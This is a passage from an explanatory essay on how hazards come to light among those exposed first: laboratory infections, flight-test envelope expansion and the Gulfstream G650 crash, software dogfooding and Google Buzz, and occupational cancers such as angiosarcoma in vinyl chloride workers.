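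The largest *Salmonella* outbreak that Blacksell and colleagues list shows how easily common infections escape notice. In 2010 and 2011, 109 people in 38 American states caught *Salmonella* from microbiology laboratories, most of them in teaching or hospital work, and one died. Some were children who lived with someone who worked or studied in one. No single laboratory could have seen the pattern, which officials found through a national system that compares bacteria from patients to detect contaminated food. *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s* reports genomic evidence that one widely sold laboratory strain of *Salmonella* escaped on several occasions. Its close relatives now turn up in rivers and on vegetables.

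In May 1977 an influenza virus that had been absent for about 20 years reappeared in north-eastern China and spread worldwide, causing mostly mild illness in people under 21. It closely resembled strains from 1949 and 1950, which suggested that someone had kept it frozen and that it had escaped during laboratory or vaccine work. Nobody has identified the first person infected. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied an accident, and Dhawan and colleagues write that Western scientists avoided the subject to preserve cooperation during the Cold War. Most researchers accepted a laboratory release only around 2009. The mildness of the illness helps explain the lack of early alarm, but politics accounts for much of the later delay.

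Infections also go unrecorded because workers fear punishment and stigma, as biosafety specialists widely acknowledge. The harm to those held responsible can be severe. Henry Bedson, who ran the Birmingham smallpox laboratory, killed himself while Parker was still in hospital. Nobody can measure how many infections go unreported for this reason. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the gaps in earlier lists partly to their reliance on self-reported accidents. Some laboratories had no reporting procedure at all. World Health Organization investigators found none at the Taiwanese institute where the scientist caught SARS.

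American specialists have proposed a national reporting system that would punish no one and allow anonymous reports, but the United States requires reports only for infections with its most dangerous listed microbes. Canada collects reports of exposures as well as infections. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* describes 322 reported incidents in which 668 people were exposed. Nine of them fell ill, and none infected anyone else. Because the reports include people who stayed well, Canadian officials, unlike Sulkin and Pike, can calculate the risk of falling ill after exposure in a reported incident, which was 1.3 per cent.

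## How does flight testing expose pilots to danger by degrees?

Laboratory workers usually met microbes by accident, often without noticing. Test pilots approach a danger on purpose, and a good test programme controls how much of it they meet on each flight. An aircraft's *envelope* is the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres within which it can fly safely. Before the first flight, designers can only estimate where the edges lie. *Envelope expansion* means flying the aircraft in small steps towards those edges and checking the data at each step:

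1. Engineers predict how the aircraft will behave, using calculations, wind-tunnel models and tests on the ground.
2. The pilot flies a point well inside the predicted limit while instruments record the response.
3. Engineers compare the measurements with the prediction.
4. If the two agree, the pilot moves to the next speed, altitude or angle. If they disagree, flying stops until someone can explain why.

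### Flutter, a worked example

A gust makes any wing shake a little, and the air normally damps the shaking. Above a certain speed, the airflow can feed the vibration instead, making it grow until the structure breaks. This is called flutter. It mostly threatens fast aircraft, although home-built aircraft have fluttered at 55 miles per hour (Kehoe, 1995, *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*).

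Early pilots flew an aircraft to its maximum speed and watched whether it stayed steady. In 1935 a German engineer named Von Schlippe tried a safer method. He shook the aircraft in flight with a spinning off-centre weight, measured the size of the vibration, and repeated this at increasing speeds. The vibration should grow steeply as the aircraft nears the speed at which it starts to flutter, so the crew could stop before reaching it. The method worked on several aircraft until a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during tests in 1938, probably because the shaking was too weak and the instruments too poor to reveal the danger.

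Engineers now usually measure how quickly a vibration dies away. Suppose that at 300 knots (nautical miles per hour) each swing of a wingtip is 30 per cent smaller than the last, at 350 knots 25 per cent smaller, and at 400 knots 20 per cent smaller. The loss falls by 5 points every 50 knots, so a straight line through these results reaches zero, where flutter begins, at 600 knots. If the engineers then measure a loss of 10 per cent at 425 knots, instead of the 17.5 per cent expected from that line, they should stop at once, because a line through the last two points reaches zero at 450 knots.

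These numbers are invented, but they show why the steps must be small. At 400 knots the crew seemed to have a margin of 200 knots, and one step later they had 25. Kehoe writes that engineers cannot accurately extrapolate the trend to higher speeds, and that an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. For the same reason, NASA engineers Rick Lind and Marty Brenner advise test teams to rely heavily on flight data at the high-speed points in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter-Prediction Methods* (NASA Tech Briefs, 2003). Another note in NASA Tech Briefs calls flutter testing very dangerous because predictions are often unreliable.

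The aircraft radios its measurements to the ground, where computers work out the trend almost immediately and a test director decides whether to continue. A successful test takes the aircraft beyond any conditions its customers will fly it in. Boeing's 787 reached Mach 0.97 (97 per cent of the speed of sound) in testing, according to Flightline Weekly (2018), while its normal range extends to Mach 0.85.

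### How many test pilots died

In the early jet years most of this monitoring did not exist. The first American jet, the XP-59A of 1942, carried instruments for at most about 20 measurements and could not radio any of them to the ground. Engineers measured the force on the control stick with a modified fish scale. The programme still ended without a serious accident, partly because pilots could land on a huge dry lake bed in California after an engine failure.

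The airfield beside the lake bed became the centre of American flight testing, and its accident rate rose as aircraft became faster and more complicated. At least 13 people died there in 1948, according to *Ad Inexplorata* (1996), the Air Force Flight Test Center's official history of the base. The true number may be higher because the records are very incomplete. One of them was Captain Glen Edwards, who died when a flying-wing bomber crashed. The base is now named after him.

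The Los Angeles Times' *Test Pilots* reports that about 55 military and civilian test pilots were killed at Edwards between the late 1940s and the mid-1990s, a little more than one a year. Thirteen people died there in 1948, almost a quarter of that total if all of them were test pilots, which is uncertain. Without the number of pilots or flights, these figures don't show how dangerous the work was.

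NASA counts 199 flights of the X-15, a rocket plane of the 1960s, and one death, that of Major Michael Adams in November 1967. That is a death rate of 0.5 per cent per flight. A rate based on one death is imprecise, and another 199 flights at the same risk could easily have led to no deaths or two. The X-15 was also an extreme aircraft, so its death rate is a poor guide to the risk of testing a business jet.

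For recent decades there are lists of accidents but no comparable rate. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Aircraft Accidents and Significant Incidents* gives the crew, deaths, date and cause of each accident, but not the hours test crews flew without one. The committee is a joint body that the Society of Experimental Test Pilots helped set up in 1994. One entry describes a Bombardier Challenger 604, a business jet that crashed on takeoff at Wichita, Kansas, in October 2000, killing all three people aboard. Its nose came up at about twice the normal rate, and the aircraft apparently stalled and rolled to the right.

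### What has to be true for small steps to be safe

Testing in small steps protects a pilot only if the danger rises gradually, signs of trouble appear before the aircraft fails, and someone stops the test when the data don't match the prediction.

The danger in flight testing can also rise suddenly. As aircraft became longer and thinner, with most of their weight in the fuselage, pilots began to experience a violent loss of control that engineers called inertia coupling. It nearly killed Chuck Yeager in December 1953, when he flew the X-1A rocket plane to Mach 2.44.

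A test can also miss signs of danger. In the 1950s engineers tested an aircraft's tail fin by having the pilot kick the rudder, and they saw no flutter. When they shook the fin harder with small rockets, it fluttered at 5 knots below the speed it had already passed, so the pilot had flown beyond the flutter speed without knowing it.

A test can go ahead despite a correct warning. Before anyone flew the X-2 rocket plane to Mach 3, wind-tunnel and simulator studies and data from earlier flights suggested that it would become severely unstable near that speed. Pete Everest, who had flown it to Mach 2.87, reported that its controls were only marginally effective at high speed. In September 1956 Captain Mel Apt, on his first flight in the aircraft, reached Mach 3.2, a large step beyond Everest's speed. The X-2 tumbled out of control and he died.

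### The Gulfstream G650

On 2 April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet still in testing crashed during takeoff at Roswell, New Mexico, killing two pilots and two flight test engineers. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012).

The crew were practising a takeoff with a failed engine. They accelerated along the runway, pulled the right engine back to idle at 105 knots, raised the nose and climbed. They aimed to be at 135 knots at a height of 35 feet. Gulfstream had guaranteed that the G650 could take off in about 6,000 feet, and a higher speed would use more runway. All 11 takeoffs completed that day exceeded the target speed by 4 to 12 knots.

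The target speed was too low. Gulfstream had chosen the lowest speed the regulations allowed, then worked backwards to the speeds for raising the nose and leaving the ground, using speed differences from an older jet. It never checked with a simulation whether the G650 could fly those speeds. After the crash, it raised the target for the same conditions to 150 knots.

Before the crash, the team tried having pilots raise the nose sooner so that the aircraft would reach 35 feet before gaining so much speed. But a wing stalls and loses much of its lift if it meets the air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack. The stall angle is smaller near the ground. Gulfstream allowed 1.6 degrees for this difference and predicted a stall at 13.1 degrees. It set the control column to shake as a warning at 12.3 degrees, but the right wing stalled at about 11.2.

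The G650 had stalled near the ground twice before. Both times it rolled 8 degrees to the right just after takeoff, without any command from the pilot, and the crew recovered by lowering the nose.

| Flight | Predicted stall angle | Actual stall angle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88, 16 November 2010 | 12.2° | 11.6° | Rolled, recovered |
| 132, 14 March 2011 | 12.2° | 11.0° | Rolled, recovered |
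| 153, 2 April 2011 | 13.1° | 11.2° | Crashed |

After flight 88 the team blamed the pilot for raising the nose too far and repeated the test immediately. They added a sensible rule requiring the pilot to have recent practice or work up to the manoeuvre in stages, but they did not examine the stall angle. Later that month the pilot showed colleagues that the angle of attack had peaked at 11.5 degrees, and nobody asked whether the aircraft had stalled at a lower angle than predicted.

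After flight 132, the engineer in charge of the takeoff tests suspected a stall. But the recorded angle had been 11.5 degrees, and he expected no stall below 13. He and a senior test pilot relied on that prediction to conclude that something else had caused the roll, when the roll was evidence that the prediction was wrong. (The NTSB puts the company's prediction for that flight at 12.2 degrees, which is also above the recorded angle.)

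The prediction then rose to 13.1 degrees and became less accurate. Part of the rise came from a different flap setting, but the engineer had also reduced the allowance for ground effect from 2 degrees to 1.6. The investigators found it should have been 3 or more. Gulfstream had raised the threshold for the stall warning because warnings kept interrupting tests, which cut the supposed safety margin from 1.5 degrees to 0.8.

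Under the US Naval Test Pilot School's manual, testing stops after an unexpected result until someone has analysed and explained it. Gulfstream had no procedure that enforced such a rule, although it had investigated similar rolls while testing two earlier jets. One of those aircraft had struck the runway with its wingtip and the other had landed hard. The G650 rolls did no damage, which may have made them easier to explain away. Gulfstream's chief test pilot suggested that the company's response also differed because the earlier rolls had happened during official certification flights, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took part. The FAA had no formal authority over the company's own development flights.

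By the day of the crash, the engineer had told the team to abandon a takeoff if the nose reached 11 degrees, but he had not said when in the takeoff the limit stopped applying, and it was not in the written instructions. None of the five people following the test from a trailer was assigned to watch for it. On the tenth takeoff, the nose reached 11 degrees half a second after the aircraft left the ground. An engineer in the trailer radioed that the angle was a little high. The pilot replied that he was trying to catch the target speed, and the testing continued.

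On the twelfth takeoff, the pilot did not pause at the planned pitch of 9 degrees. The wing stalled almost as soon as the wheels lifted off, and the control column began to shake, warning of a stall, nearly two seconds later. The aircraft rolled right, dragged its wingtip, ran off the runway and hit a concrete structure. All four people aboard survived the impact but died in the fire.

Despite clear signs of danger, the assumption that someone would stop the test when the data and the prediction disagreed proved wrong. The investigators concluded that the data from the two earlier rolls were enough to calculate the real stall angle. Each of the two pilots in the cockpit had been flying during one of those rolls, so the people most exposed to the hazard had already encountered it without recognising it. Even on the last morning they were taking small steps, pausing more briefly each time before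 raising the nose further, but they believed the limit was about two degrees further away than it was.

The schedule made stopping harder. Gulfstream had publicly promised to have the G650 certified by the third quarter of 2011, but delays had used up much of the time. One engineer was both running the takeoff tests and analysing the results. Data from the November flights could have shown that the target speeds were too low, but he finished a draft report on them only a week before the crash. Two days before the crash, the FAA wrote to Gulfstream that the company's pace was unrealistic. A Gulfstream director told investigators that managers had avoided extending the schedule because people would then "take it a little bit easier".

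Gulfstream accepted full responsibility but denied that schedule pressure had contributed, though it conceded that an ambitious timetable might have made staff reluctant to challenge assumptions. The NTSB thought the pressure had contributed because the company's procedures were too weak to counter it. The NTSB's view is more convincing, although the schedule does not explain the original mistake. Some published research supported the engineer's assumption that a wing's maximum lift is the same near the ground as high up, and he could have made the same error with more time, but a slower programme would have had a better chance of catching it.

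### Does the pilots' exposure protect passengers?

The G650's later passengers did benefit. Gulfstream raised the takeoff speeds, adjusted the stall warning to account for height above the ground, and increased engine thrust by 5 per cent so that the aircraft could still take off within the guaranteed runway length. It also began comparing each test takeoff with a simulation at the test site, so that it could stop testing if the results differed. The FAA certified the aircraft in September 2012, about a year late.

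Test pilots are good at finding faults in how an aircraft handles if the faults appear under the conditions they plan to fly. At Edwards in the 1950s, they found that two new fighters, the F-101 and the F-104, tended to pitch up violently at high angles of attack. Several aircraft crashed before engineers devised a system to prevent the pitch-up. Testers also have to imagine a less skilled pilot. American rules require takeoff procedures that crews of average skill can carry out consistently, and the G650 pilots themselves doubted that the abrupt pull on the controls they had tried would meet that requirement.

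Test pilots' findings protect others only if someone acts on them. In 1953 Everest reported that the F-100 fighter had serious stability problems and needed substantial changes before production. The manufacturer persuaded the Air Force to let ordinary fighter pilots try it. They loved its speed but lacked the training to find its faults, and the Air Force ordered it unchanged. Soon after it entered service, four aircraft broke up in the air and two pilots died. The Air Force had to modify more than 70 aircraft. This account comes from the centre where Everest worked, which had an interest in showing the value of its test pilots, but the losses support his warning. Manufacturers also have to pass on what their pilots find, and Boeing's handling of simulator findings about the 737 MAX later raised questions about whether it had done so.

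Testing is much less likely to find faults that need a rare combination of conditions. Suppose a dangerous combination occurs once in 100,000 flights. A test programme of 2,000 flights has about a 2 per cent chance of meeting it, while an airline fleet of 200 aircraft, each making five flights a day, will meet it about once every 100 days. Software firms can limit the harm with staged release, giving the product to a small group first, but even a small airline fleet would expose passengers to the fault.

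The Transavia PL12/T-400, a small aircraft, showed no problems in its 1986 flutter tests. The testers had shaken it by moving the control surfaces and flying through whatever turbulence they met. A later flight in rough weather shook the aircraft harder, and its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently.

Airline passengers faced a rarer form of the same hazard in the Lockheed Electra, a propeller airliner. Aircraft makers of the period did test for flutter, and Bartley's *Flight Flutter Testing of Multi-Jet Aircraft* describes Boeing's tests on the prototype of its 707 airliner. Yet in March 1960 an Electra cruising in clear weather lost its right wing over Indiana and crashed, killing everyone aboard. It was the second Electra to break up in flight. Engineers then tested a one-eighth-scale model in a NASA wind tunnel. According to Plane & Pilot's *Fixing Flutter Is Nothing New*, they found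 that certain combinations of engine, propeller and airspeed made the engine and propeller wobble three times a second, the same rate at which the wings naturally fluttered.

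## What do software teams find, and miss, when they use their own products?

A software team can let its product fail hundreds of times before release, because a crash usually destroys some of the programmer's work rather than killing someone. Many teams therefore start using their own product, a practice called dogfooding, before it is finished.

The term "dogfooding" comes from Microsoft. According to GeekWire's *Eat your own dog food*, a sales executive named Jim Harris used to ask after presentations whether the dogs would eat the dog food, meaning whether anyone would want the product. In the 1980s Paul Maritz was running LAN Manager, a Microsoft networking product with no customers, and he emailed his team that they would have to become the users and eat their own dog food. Brian Valentine, an engineering leader, set up an internal server called "dogfood", and the name stuck.

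### Windows NT

Microsoft's developers worked on the Windows NT operating system for more than two years before its release in July 1993. An operating system runs everything else on a computer, so programmers who used NT all day could hardly avoid its faults. Most software projects of the time combined their separately written pieces only occasionally. Zachary (1993) reported in *Climbing the Peak*, a Wall Street Journal article, that Dave Cutler, who led the NT team, wanted a complete new version, or *build*, almost every morning so that his programmers could run it.

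*Programming Windows*, a history of the system, dates the start of dogfooding in the build lab to March 1991. Graphics followed, then networking in August, after which a server crash affected the whole team. Cutler wanted his programmers under this pressure because people who had to live with a fault would fix it quickly and write their next code more carefully. It seems to have worked. Steven Sinofsky, then a junior manager at Microsoft, recalls in Hardcore Software's *I Shipped, Therefore I Am* that by July 1992 each day's build was reliable enough for the team to work on.

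This method disrupts work far more as a team grows. A mistake on a programmer's own machine affects only that programmer, but a mistake in the shared code affects everyone. In his slides *Windows A Software Engineering Odyssey*, Lucovsky, one of the first NT programmers, estimates that each programmer let about two such mistakes through a year. With 200 programmers, that made 400 a year, or about one a day, and each took 20 minutes to fix. On Windows 2000, a later version of NT, 1,400 programmers each let through about four a year, and each took 40 minutes to fix. That made 15 mistakes and about ten hours of repairs a day, so the shared code was broken for much of every day. Microsoft then gave each team its own copy of the code, so that one team's mistake no longer stopped the others.

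Daily use was worse at revealing missing features that the programmers did not need. Later in 1991, Maritz asked the project's leaders whether he could store a spreadsheet in NT that only Bill Gates, the head of Microsoft, could open. He could not, and adding the security that business customers wanted took several more months. The programmers had been running NT every day without finding this a problem. They probably had little reason to hide files from one another, since Lucovsky describes a team in which everyone owned all the code.

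Customers who tried NT in 1992 told Gates that it was too slow, needed too much memory and was unproven at running existing Windows programs. Microsoft's team chose 200 of those programs to adapt. In May 1993, weeks before release, about 40 of them still ran poorly or only passably, and a popular publishing program sometimes would not print. NT also had to work with more than 600 kinds of printer, far more than any office would have.

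The staff's preferences also affected which faults they could find. Cutler wanted NT to run equally well on Intel and Mips processors. Programmers eager for the latest Intel version once persuaded the chief builder to release it separately, and Cutler overruled him the next morning. If he hadn't, fewer people would have used the Mips version and found its faults.

### Staff as testers

The argument for dogfooding is that employees want the faults fixed, can report them at once and often understand them well enough to fix them. Seven practitioners interviewed for *User Feedback in Continuous Software Engineering* (2024) said their teams acted as test users of their own products, which they valued as quick and cheap. A developer of a mobile banking app described noticing a bug while using the app and deciding to fix it the next day. Practitioners also found it helpful when developers had experience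 in the field their product served, because those developers could better imagine what a customer would think of it.

Employees do not always volunteer to use their company's new software. Microsoft (2005) published an engineer's account of how he got colleagues to try a new network protocol, the software that lets computers exchange data. He put useful documents on his own machine, and anyone who wanted them had to install the protocol first. Many did, and he found various interesting bugs this way. His colleagues were using the protocol for something they needed, which is the main difference between dogfooding and an ordinary test.

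Employees can get bored when they are only testing a product. Meta, the owner of Facebook, gives its employees simulated accounts among artificial users so that they can try out features. About 21,000 employees had used one by August 2023, according to *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (2024). They developed "test fatigue" when the accounts were full of random text and pictures, and became more engaged when they could choose topics that interested them.

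Dogfooding can also disrupt a team's own work. Microsoft (2011) described the Windows team running an unfinished email server on an unfinished version of Windows. When a fault in one exposed a fault in the other, the whole Windows division could be unable to send email. The company accepted these fairly rare outages because customers would otherwise have had them.

Relying on staff to find faults is open to the objection that experts learn to work around them. By the time of Windows 2000, Microsoft's programmers needed a week to set up a new machine with the system that stored their code, and two hours a day to keep their copy current. A replacement cut the setup to three hours and the daily update to five minutes. Microsoft did not sell the old system, but its users were skilled programmers who lost time to it every day, and the company did not settle on a replacement until March 1999, long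 after customers with a choice would have switched.

Colleagues may also forgive one another's mistakes, or resent people who don't. Zachary found that NT's programmers were glad when testers exposed errors, but complained when the tests seemed too brutal and revealed too many. Cutler sometimes thought the testers were too rigorous. Every night the testers ran the new build on about 200 computers under strains that rarely occur in real use, and even on a very good night 2 per cent of the machines failed.

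It is hard to tell how many faults dogfooding finds that other methods would miss. In the last week of April 1993 the NT team fixed 1,132 bugs and found 713 more that were serious enough to fix, but these totals do not separate bugs found through the programmers' daily use from those found by testers or reported by customers. The seven practitioners in the interview study gave their opinions of the method, which are weaker evidence than a bug count.

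### Staged release

Many companies now use dogfooding as the first step of a staged release. Facebook's *Rapid release at massive scale* describes how new code that passes automated tests goes first to the company's employees. Alerts block the release if something has become worse, and engineers can also stop it with an emergency button. The code then goes to 2 per cent of the live service, where Facebook looks especially for unusual cases that its tests and employees may have missed. If there are no further alerts, the code goes to everyone, and software collects users' complaints and flags anything odd.

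The small group helps because a company can compare it with everyone else at the same moment. Suppose the old version fails in 10 of every 10,000 sessions and the new version runs for 200,000 sessions. If the new version is no worse, it should fail about 200 times. The count would usually fall between about 170 and 230 by chance, so 260 failures would be a good reason to stop the rollout. The comparison must cover the same hours, because failure rates can change with the time of day and traffic.

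The final step is *rollback*, which means returning to the previous version. Asana, which makes software for managing work, gives each new version to its own employees first. It says a release takes three to four minutes and a rollback takes about one minute.

A comparison of error rates still misses rare faults. A new fault that affects one session in 50,000 would add only four failures to the 200 in the example above, well within normal random variation. Engineers are more likely to notice it if they sort failures by type, since four crashes with the same unfamiliar cause stand out more than a slightly higher total.

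### How much a clean trial proves

Suppose that a fault strikes one user in 50,000, and a company gives the product to 20,000 employees. Each employee has a 49,999 in 50,000 chance of escaping it. The chance that all of them escape is that number multiplied by itself 20,000 times, or about 67 per cent. So there is about a 33 per cent chance, one in three, that at least one employee sees the fault:

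1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^20,000 ≈ 0.33

If the product has 100 million users, the same fault will affect about 2,000 of them. A release to 2 per cent would expose two million people and produce about 40 cases, so the other 1,960 would be prevented if someone recognised the fault before the wider release.

When a trial produces no failures, statisticians can use the *rule of three* to estimate how common a fault could still be. If *n* people use a product and none has a failure, the true rate is probably no higher than 3 in *n*. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, where *p* is the failure rate that would give a clean trial only 5 per cent of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* is about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

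| People in the trial | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures | Chance of seeing a fault that strikes 1 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 2% |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,667 | 33% |
| 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 95% |
| 2,000,000 | 1 in 666,667 | almost 100% |

A trial in which 20,000 employees report no failures is therefore consistent with a fault that would affect 15,000 of 100 million users. This estimate is optimistic because the rule assumes that everyone who has a failure notices and reports it. If only a quarter would do so, the trial is no more informative than one with 5,000 people, and the fault could affect about one user in 1,700.

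The rule also assumes that the people in the trial are as likely as the public to encounter the fault. If the fault depends on a circumstance that no employee shares, their chance of encountering it is zero, whether the company has 20,000 employees or 200,000. For example, employees who all type in English will never encounter a fault that appears only when someone types in Arabic. In such cases, the 3/*n* limit applies only to the employees.

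### Google Buzz

Google launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail, on 9 February 2010. Buzz automatically created lists of people for each user to follow, largely from their email contacts, and made the lists public by default, so a stranger could learn whom someone wrote to most. Princeton CITP's *Google Buzzkill* (2010) quotes a commentator who imagined the Iranian or Chinese government searching the lists for political activists' unknown connections. By 18 February, Google had apologised and begun to change the service.

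Google tested Buzz on about 20,000 of its employees and told MIT Technology Review (2010) that they had found no problems. It skipped its usual Trusted Tester programme, a network of employees' friends and families. ITPro's *Google admits Buzz flaws, but says no one was hurt* reports that Todd Jackson, the product manager, conceded to the BBC that 20,000 Google employees were not the same as Gmail users "in the wild". It also reports that Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, stressed that the confusing privacy controls had hurt no one. He could hardly have known this, because someone who found a name on a public list had no reason to tell Google what they did with it.

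The problem with Google's test of Buzz was probably who the testers were, not how many there were. If one Gmail user in 1,000 had a contact that would be dangerous to reveal, such as a journalist's source or a new address hidden from a violent former partner, a random sample of 20,000 users would have included about 20 such users. Google's employees were not a random sample. They saw the public lists throughout the test, but if they used their work accounts, most of the people on their lists would have been colleagues, and those lists would have revealed little that could harm them.

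What Google asked its testers to look for may also have mattered. Dana Chisnell, a usability researcher, told MIT Technology Review that such research focused on whether people could work out mechanical tasks, such as how to add a friend. She thought a social network's designers also had to think through the implications of each feature, and that a good group of testers was very hard to find.

A staged release to ordinary Gmail users would probably have brought the same complaints from far fewer people. Alerts based on error rates would not have helped, because Buzz was publishing the lists as designed. Rollback would have helped only in part, since people could have read a list before it was taken down.

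Other faults in Buzz did not depend on who was using it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged Google with deceptive practices over the launch. Hunton's *Google settles FTC deceptive privacy practice charges regarding Google Buzz*, a law firm's summary, explains that the options for declining or leaving Buzz did not work properly, and that the privacy controls were confusing and hard to find. Any employee who had tried to decline Buzz could have discovered that the option was faulty, but people testing a new product have little reason to refuse it. Google settled in March 2011 and agreed to independent privacy audits for the next 20 years.

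## When did workers' illnesses reveal a hazard first?

Google's employees did not represent Gmail's users well, partly because a public list of contacts could do them less harm. Workers in a chemical factory, by contrast, are usually at greater risk than customers because they breathe or touch far more of a substance. They therefore fall ill sooner, more often and more severely, as Philip Landrigan, a specialist in occupational disease, wrote in a 1997 commentary on *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974), a report by the CDC, the US government's disease-control agency.

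A factory also makes it easier to see that several illnesses have one cause. The employer has a list of everyone who worked there, so a doctor can calculate what share of them fell sick. The workers share a building and sometimes a doctor, and they talk to one another.

### From chimney sweeps to a list of diseases

In 1775 the London surgeon Percivall Pott described a cancer of the scrotum in chimney sweeps and blamed "a lodgment of soot" in the folds of the skin. English sweeps sent small boys up narrow flues, and the cancer usually appeared when those boys were between 30 and 40. Doll (1975), in *Pott and the prospects for prevention*, quotes the hospital notes of a 25-year-old sweep treated in 1848, who as a boy had gone five or six years at a time without washing.

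British doctors accepted Pott's explanation at once, but doctors elsewhere resisted it because their own sweeps rarely had the disease. Differences in exposure explain this better than some other feature of English life. Scottish sweeps lowered a weighted broom from the top of the chimney, and German sweeps washed from head to foot every day. Hanover did not switch from wood to coal until 1862, and its first case in a sweep came 12 years later.

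According to Doll, every occupational cancer discovered before 1915 came to light when a doctor noticed several cases of a rare disease in people with similar jobs. He counted 19 more hazards discovered between 1915 and 1975. Doctors treating patients found seven of them in the same way. Another four came to light through statistical studies, four through laboratory results, three through post-mortem findings, and one through patients who had taken arsenic as a medicine.

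A general practitioner in the Welsh town of Clydach became suspicious when two employees of the local nickel works developed a rare cancer of the sinuses within a year, and later cases proved him right. Near Oxford, a surgeon named Macbeth noticed that many of his patients with the same cancer lived in High Wycombe. Another patient lived elsewhere, but Macbeth's colleague Hadfield pointed out that the man was a furniture worker and that High Wycombe was the centre of the furniture trade. An epidemiologist then found that one form of the cancer was about 1,500 times as common in furniture workers as in other people.

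More common cancers did not get this attention. In 1931 researchers examined the death certificates of nearly 6,000 men who had died of bladder cancer in England and Wales, and found more deaths than expected in nine of ten occupations connected with making gas from coal. Nobody followed this up for almost 30 years. Even when a great many workers died, the cause could remain in doubt. Lung cancer killed about half the miners of Schneeberg and Jáchymov in central Europe. Doctors had identified the disease as cancer by 1879, but many blamed it on dust-damaged lungs and inbreeding. They did not accept until after 1945 that radon, a radioactive gas, was responsible. By then many more miners had breathed it in the unventilated uranium mines of Colorado.

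In the 1980s, Rutstein and colleagues published a list of occupational sentinel events, diseases that should prompt a doctor to ask about a patient's work. They wanted the discovery of hazards from workers' illnesses to depend less on one alert doctor, since any doctor could consult the list.

### Vinyl chloride in Louisville

The B.F. Goodrich plant in Louisville, Kentucky, turned vinyl chloride gas into the plastic PVC in large closed vats. Workers were most heavily exposed to the gas when they opened and cleaned the vats. Until the late 1960s, the company lowered men into the vats to chip off the plastic left on the walls, which released the gas trapped in it.

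Vat cleaners in the industry had already developed an unusual disease, a loss of bone in the fingertips. *Vinyl chloride carcinogenesis* (Duck, 1975) describes how doctors noticed it in about 1965 and how a researcher named Viola tried to reproduce it in animals. He failed, but the animals got cancer, and he published this result in 1971. Because his doses were very high, an Italian researcher, Cesare Maltoni, began testing lower ones. Goodrich meanwhile switched to high-pressure hoses to prevent the bone disease, a change that probably also reduced its workers' exposure to the gas.

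By then, men at the Louisville plant had begun to die of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer of the blood vessels. The first died in April 1964. The cancer was hard to recognise, and even after biopsies, doctors diagnosed three of the first five cases only at the post-mortem. One man bled from the gut in 1963, and doctors thought he had hepatitis or cirrhosis until he died in 1973.

John Creech, the plant's physician, and Maurice Johnson, the company's medical director, had three patients with the same rare tumour. They asked about the patients' work and found that all three came from the same department. After the third death, in December 1973, they went to the authorities. NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace health, learned of the deaths on 22 January 1974. The Wall Street Journal reported them two days later, according to Nicholson, Henneberger and Seidman in *Occupational Hazards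 in the VC-PVC Industry*.

The University of Louisville's *UofL experts at the forefront of vinyl chloride health issues research* (2024) credits local surgeons with noticing the cluster and approaching the plant's managers. The surgeons who operated on the men may well have had their own suspicions. But CDC named Creech and Johnson as the source of the report in February 1974, so the case for crediting them is stronger.

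Falk, Creech and colleagues (1974), in *Hepatic Disease Among Workers at a Vinyl Chloride Polymerization Plant*, searched the plant's death records and examined its current staff. They found seven angiosarcomas, two of them through the examinations, one of those in a man with no symptoms. Four more men had liver scarring without cancer. All 11 had worked closely with the PVC process. There were no known cases among about 850 employees in other parts of the plant, such as the rubber works and the offices.

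Falk and colleagues also checked for other causes. Arsenic and thorium dioxide, a substance doctors once used in X-ray examinations, were already known to cause this tumour. Only one of the seven men had been exposed to either, when he sprayed insecticide on the family farm as a boy. Heavier exposure seemed to bring the disease on sooner. The average time from starting work to diagnosis was 15.1 years for the six patients who had cleaned vats for at least 20 months, and 23.5 years for the five who had done so for nine months or less.

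### Why five liver cancers stood out and five lung cancers would not

About 25 people a year in the United States developed angiosarcoma of the liver, in a population of roughly 210 million. That is 0.12 cases per million people a year. About 270 people worked in PVC production at Louisville, which gives 2,700 years of working life over the ten years from 1964 to 1973:

expected cases = 2,700 × 25 ÷ 210,000,000 ≈ 0.0003

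At that rate a group of 270 people would see one case in about 31,000 years. The plant had five in ten years.

The estimate is crude because it leaves out men who had left the plant and uses a national rate that includes children, who rarely get such tumours. But even if four times as many people had been at risk, and the normal rate for such men were ten times as high, the expected number of cases would be 0.013. Five cases would still be nearly 400 times that number.

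Suppose the gas had caused lung cancer instead. Doll put its death rate among British men at a little over 500 per million a year, which is good enough for a rough comparison.

| | Liver angiosarcoma | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rate per million people a year | 0.12 | 500 |
| Expected among 270 workers in ten years | 0.0003 | 1.35 |
| Cases | 5 | 5 (supposed) |
| Cases divided by expected number | about 15,000 | 3.7 |

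Five or more lung cancers where 1.35 were expected would happen by chance about once in 80 times. In a country with 1,000 factories of that size, about 12 would have five or more cases even if none of them were dangerous. If including former workers made the doctor's list four times as long, the expected number would be 5.4, and five cases would not be an excess. Most of the men would probably have smoked, so their doctors would already have had an explanation for the cancers.

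Something similar happened in the British factories that made chromates, compounds used in pigments. In 1951 a researcher named Bidstrup reported examining all 724 employees and finding one case of lung cancer. Managers and workers were convinced there was no risk. After following the men for six years, she found that they were dying of lung cancer at more than three times the normal rate. Doll thought periodic examinations were of little use against cancer, because the sick are likely to be absent on the day or to have changed jobs. He wanted firms to track everyone who had worked with a chemical, including those who had left, and compare their causes of death with the general population's.

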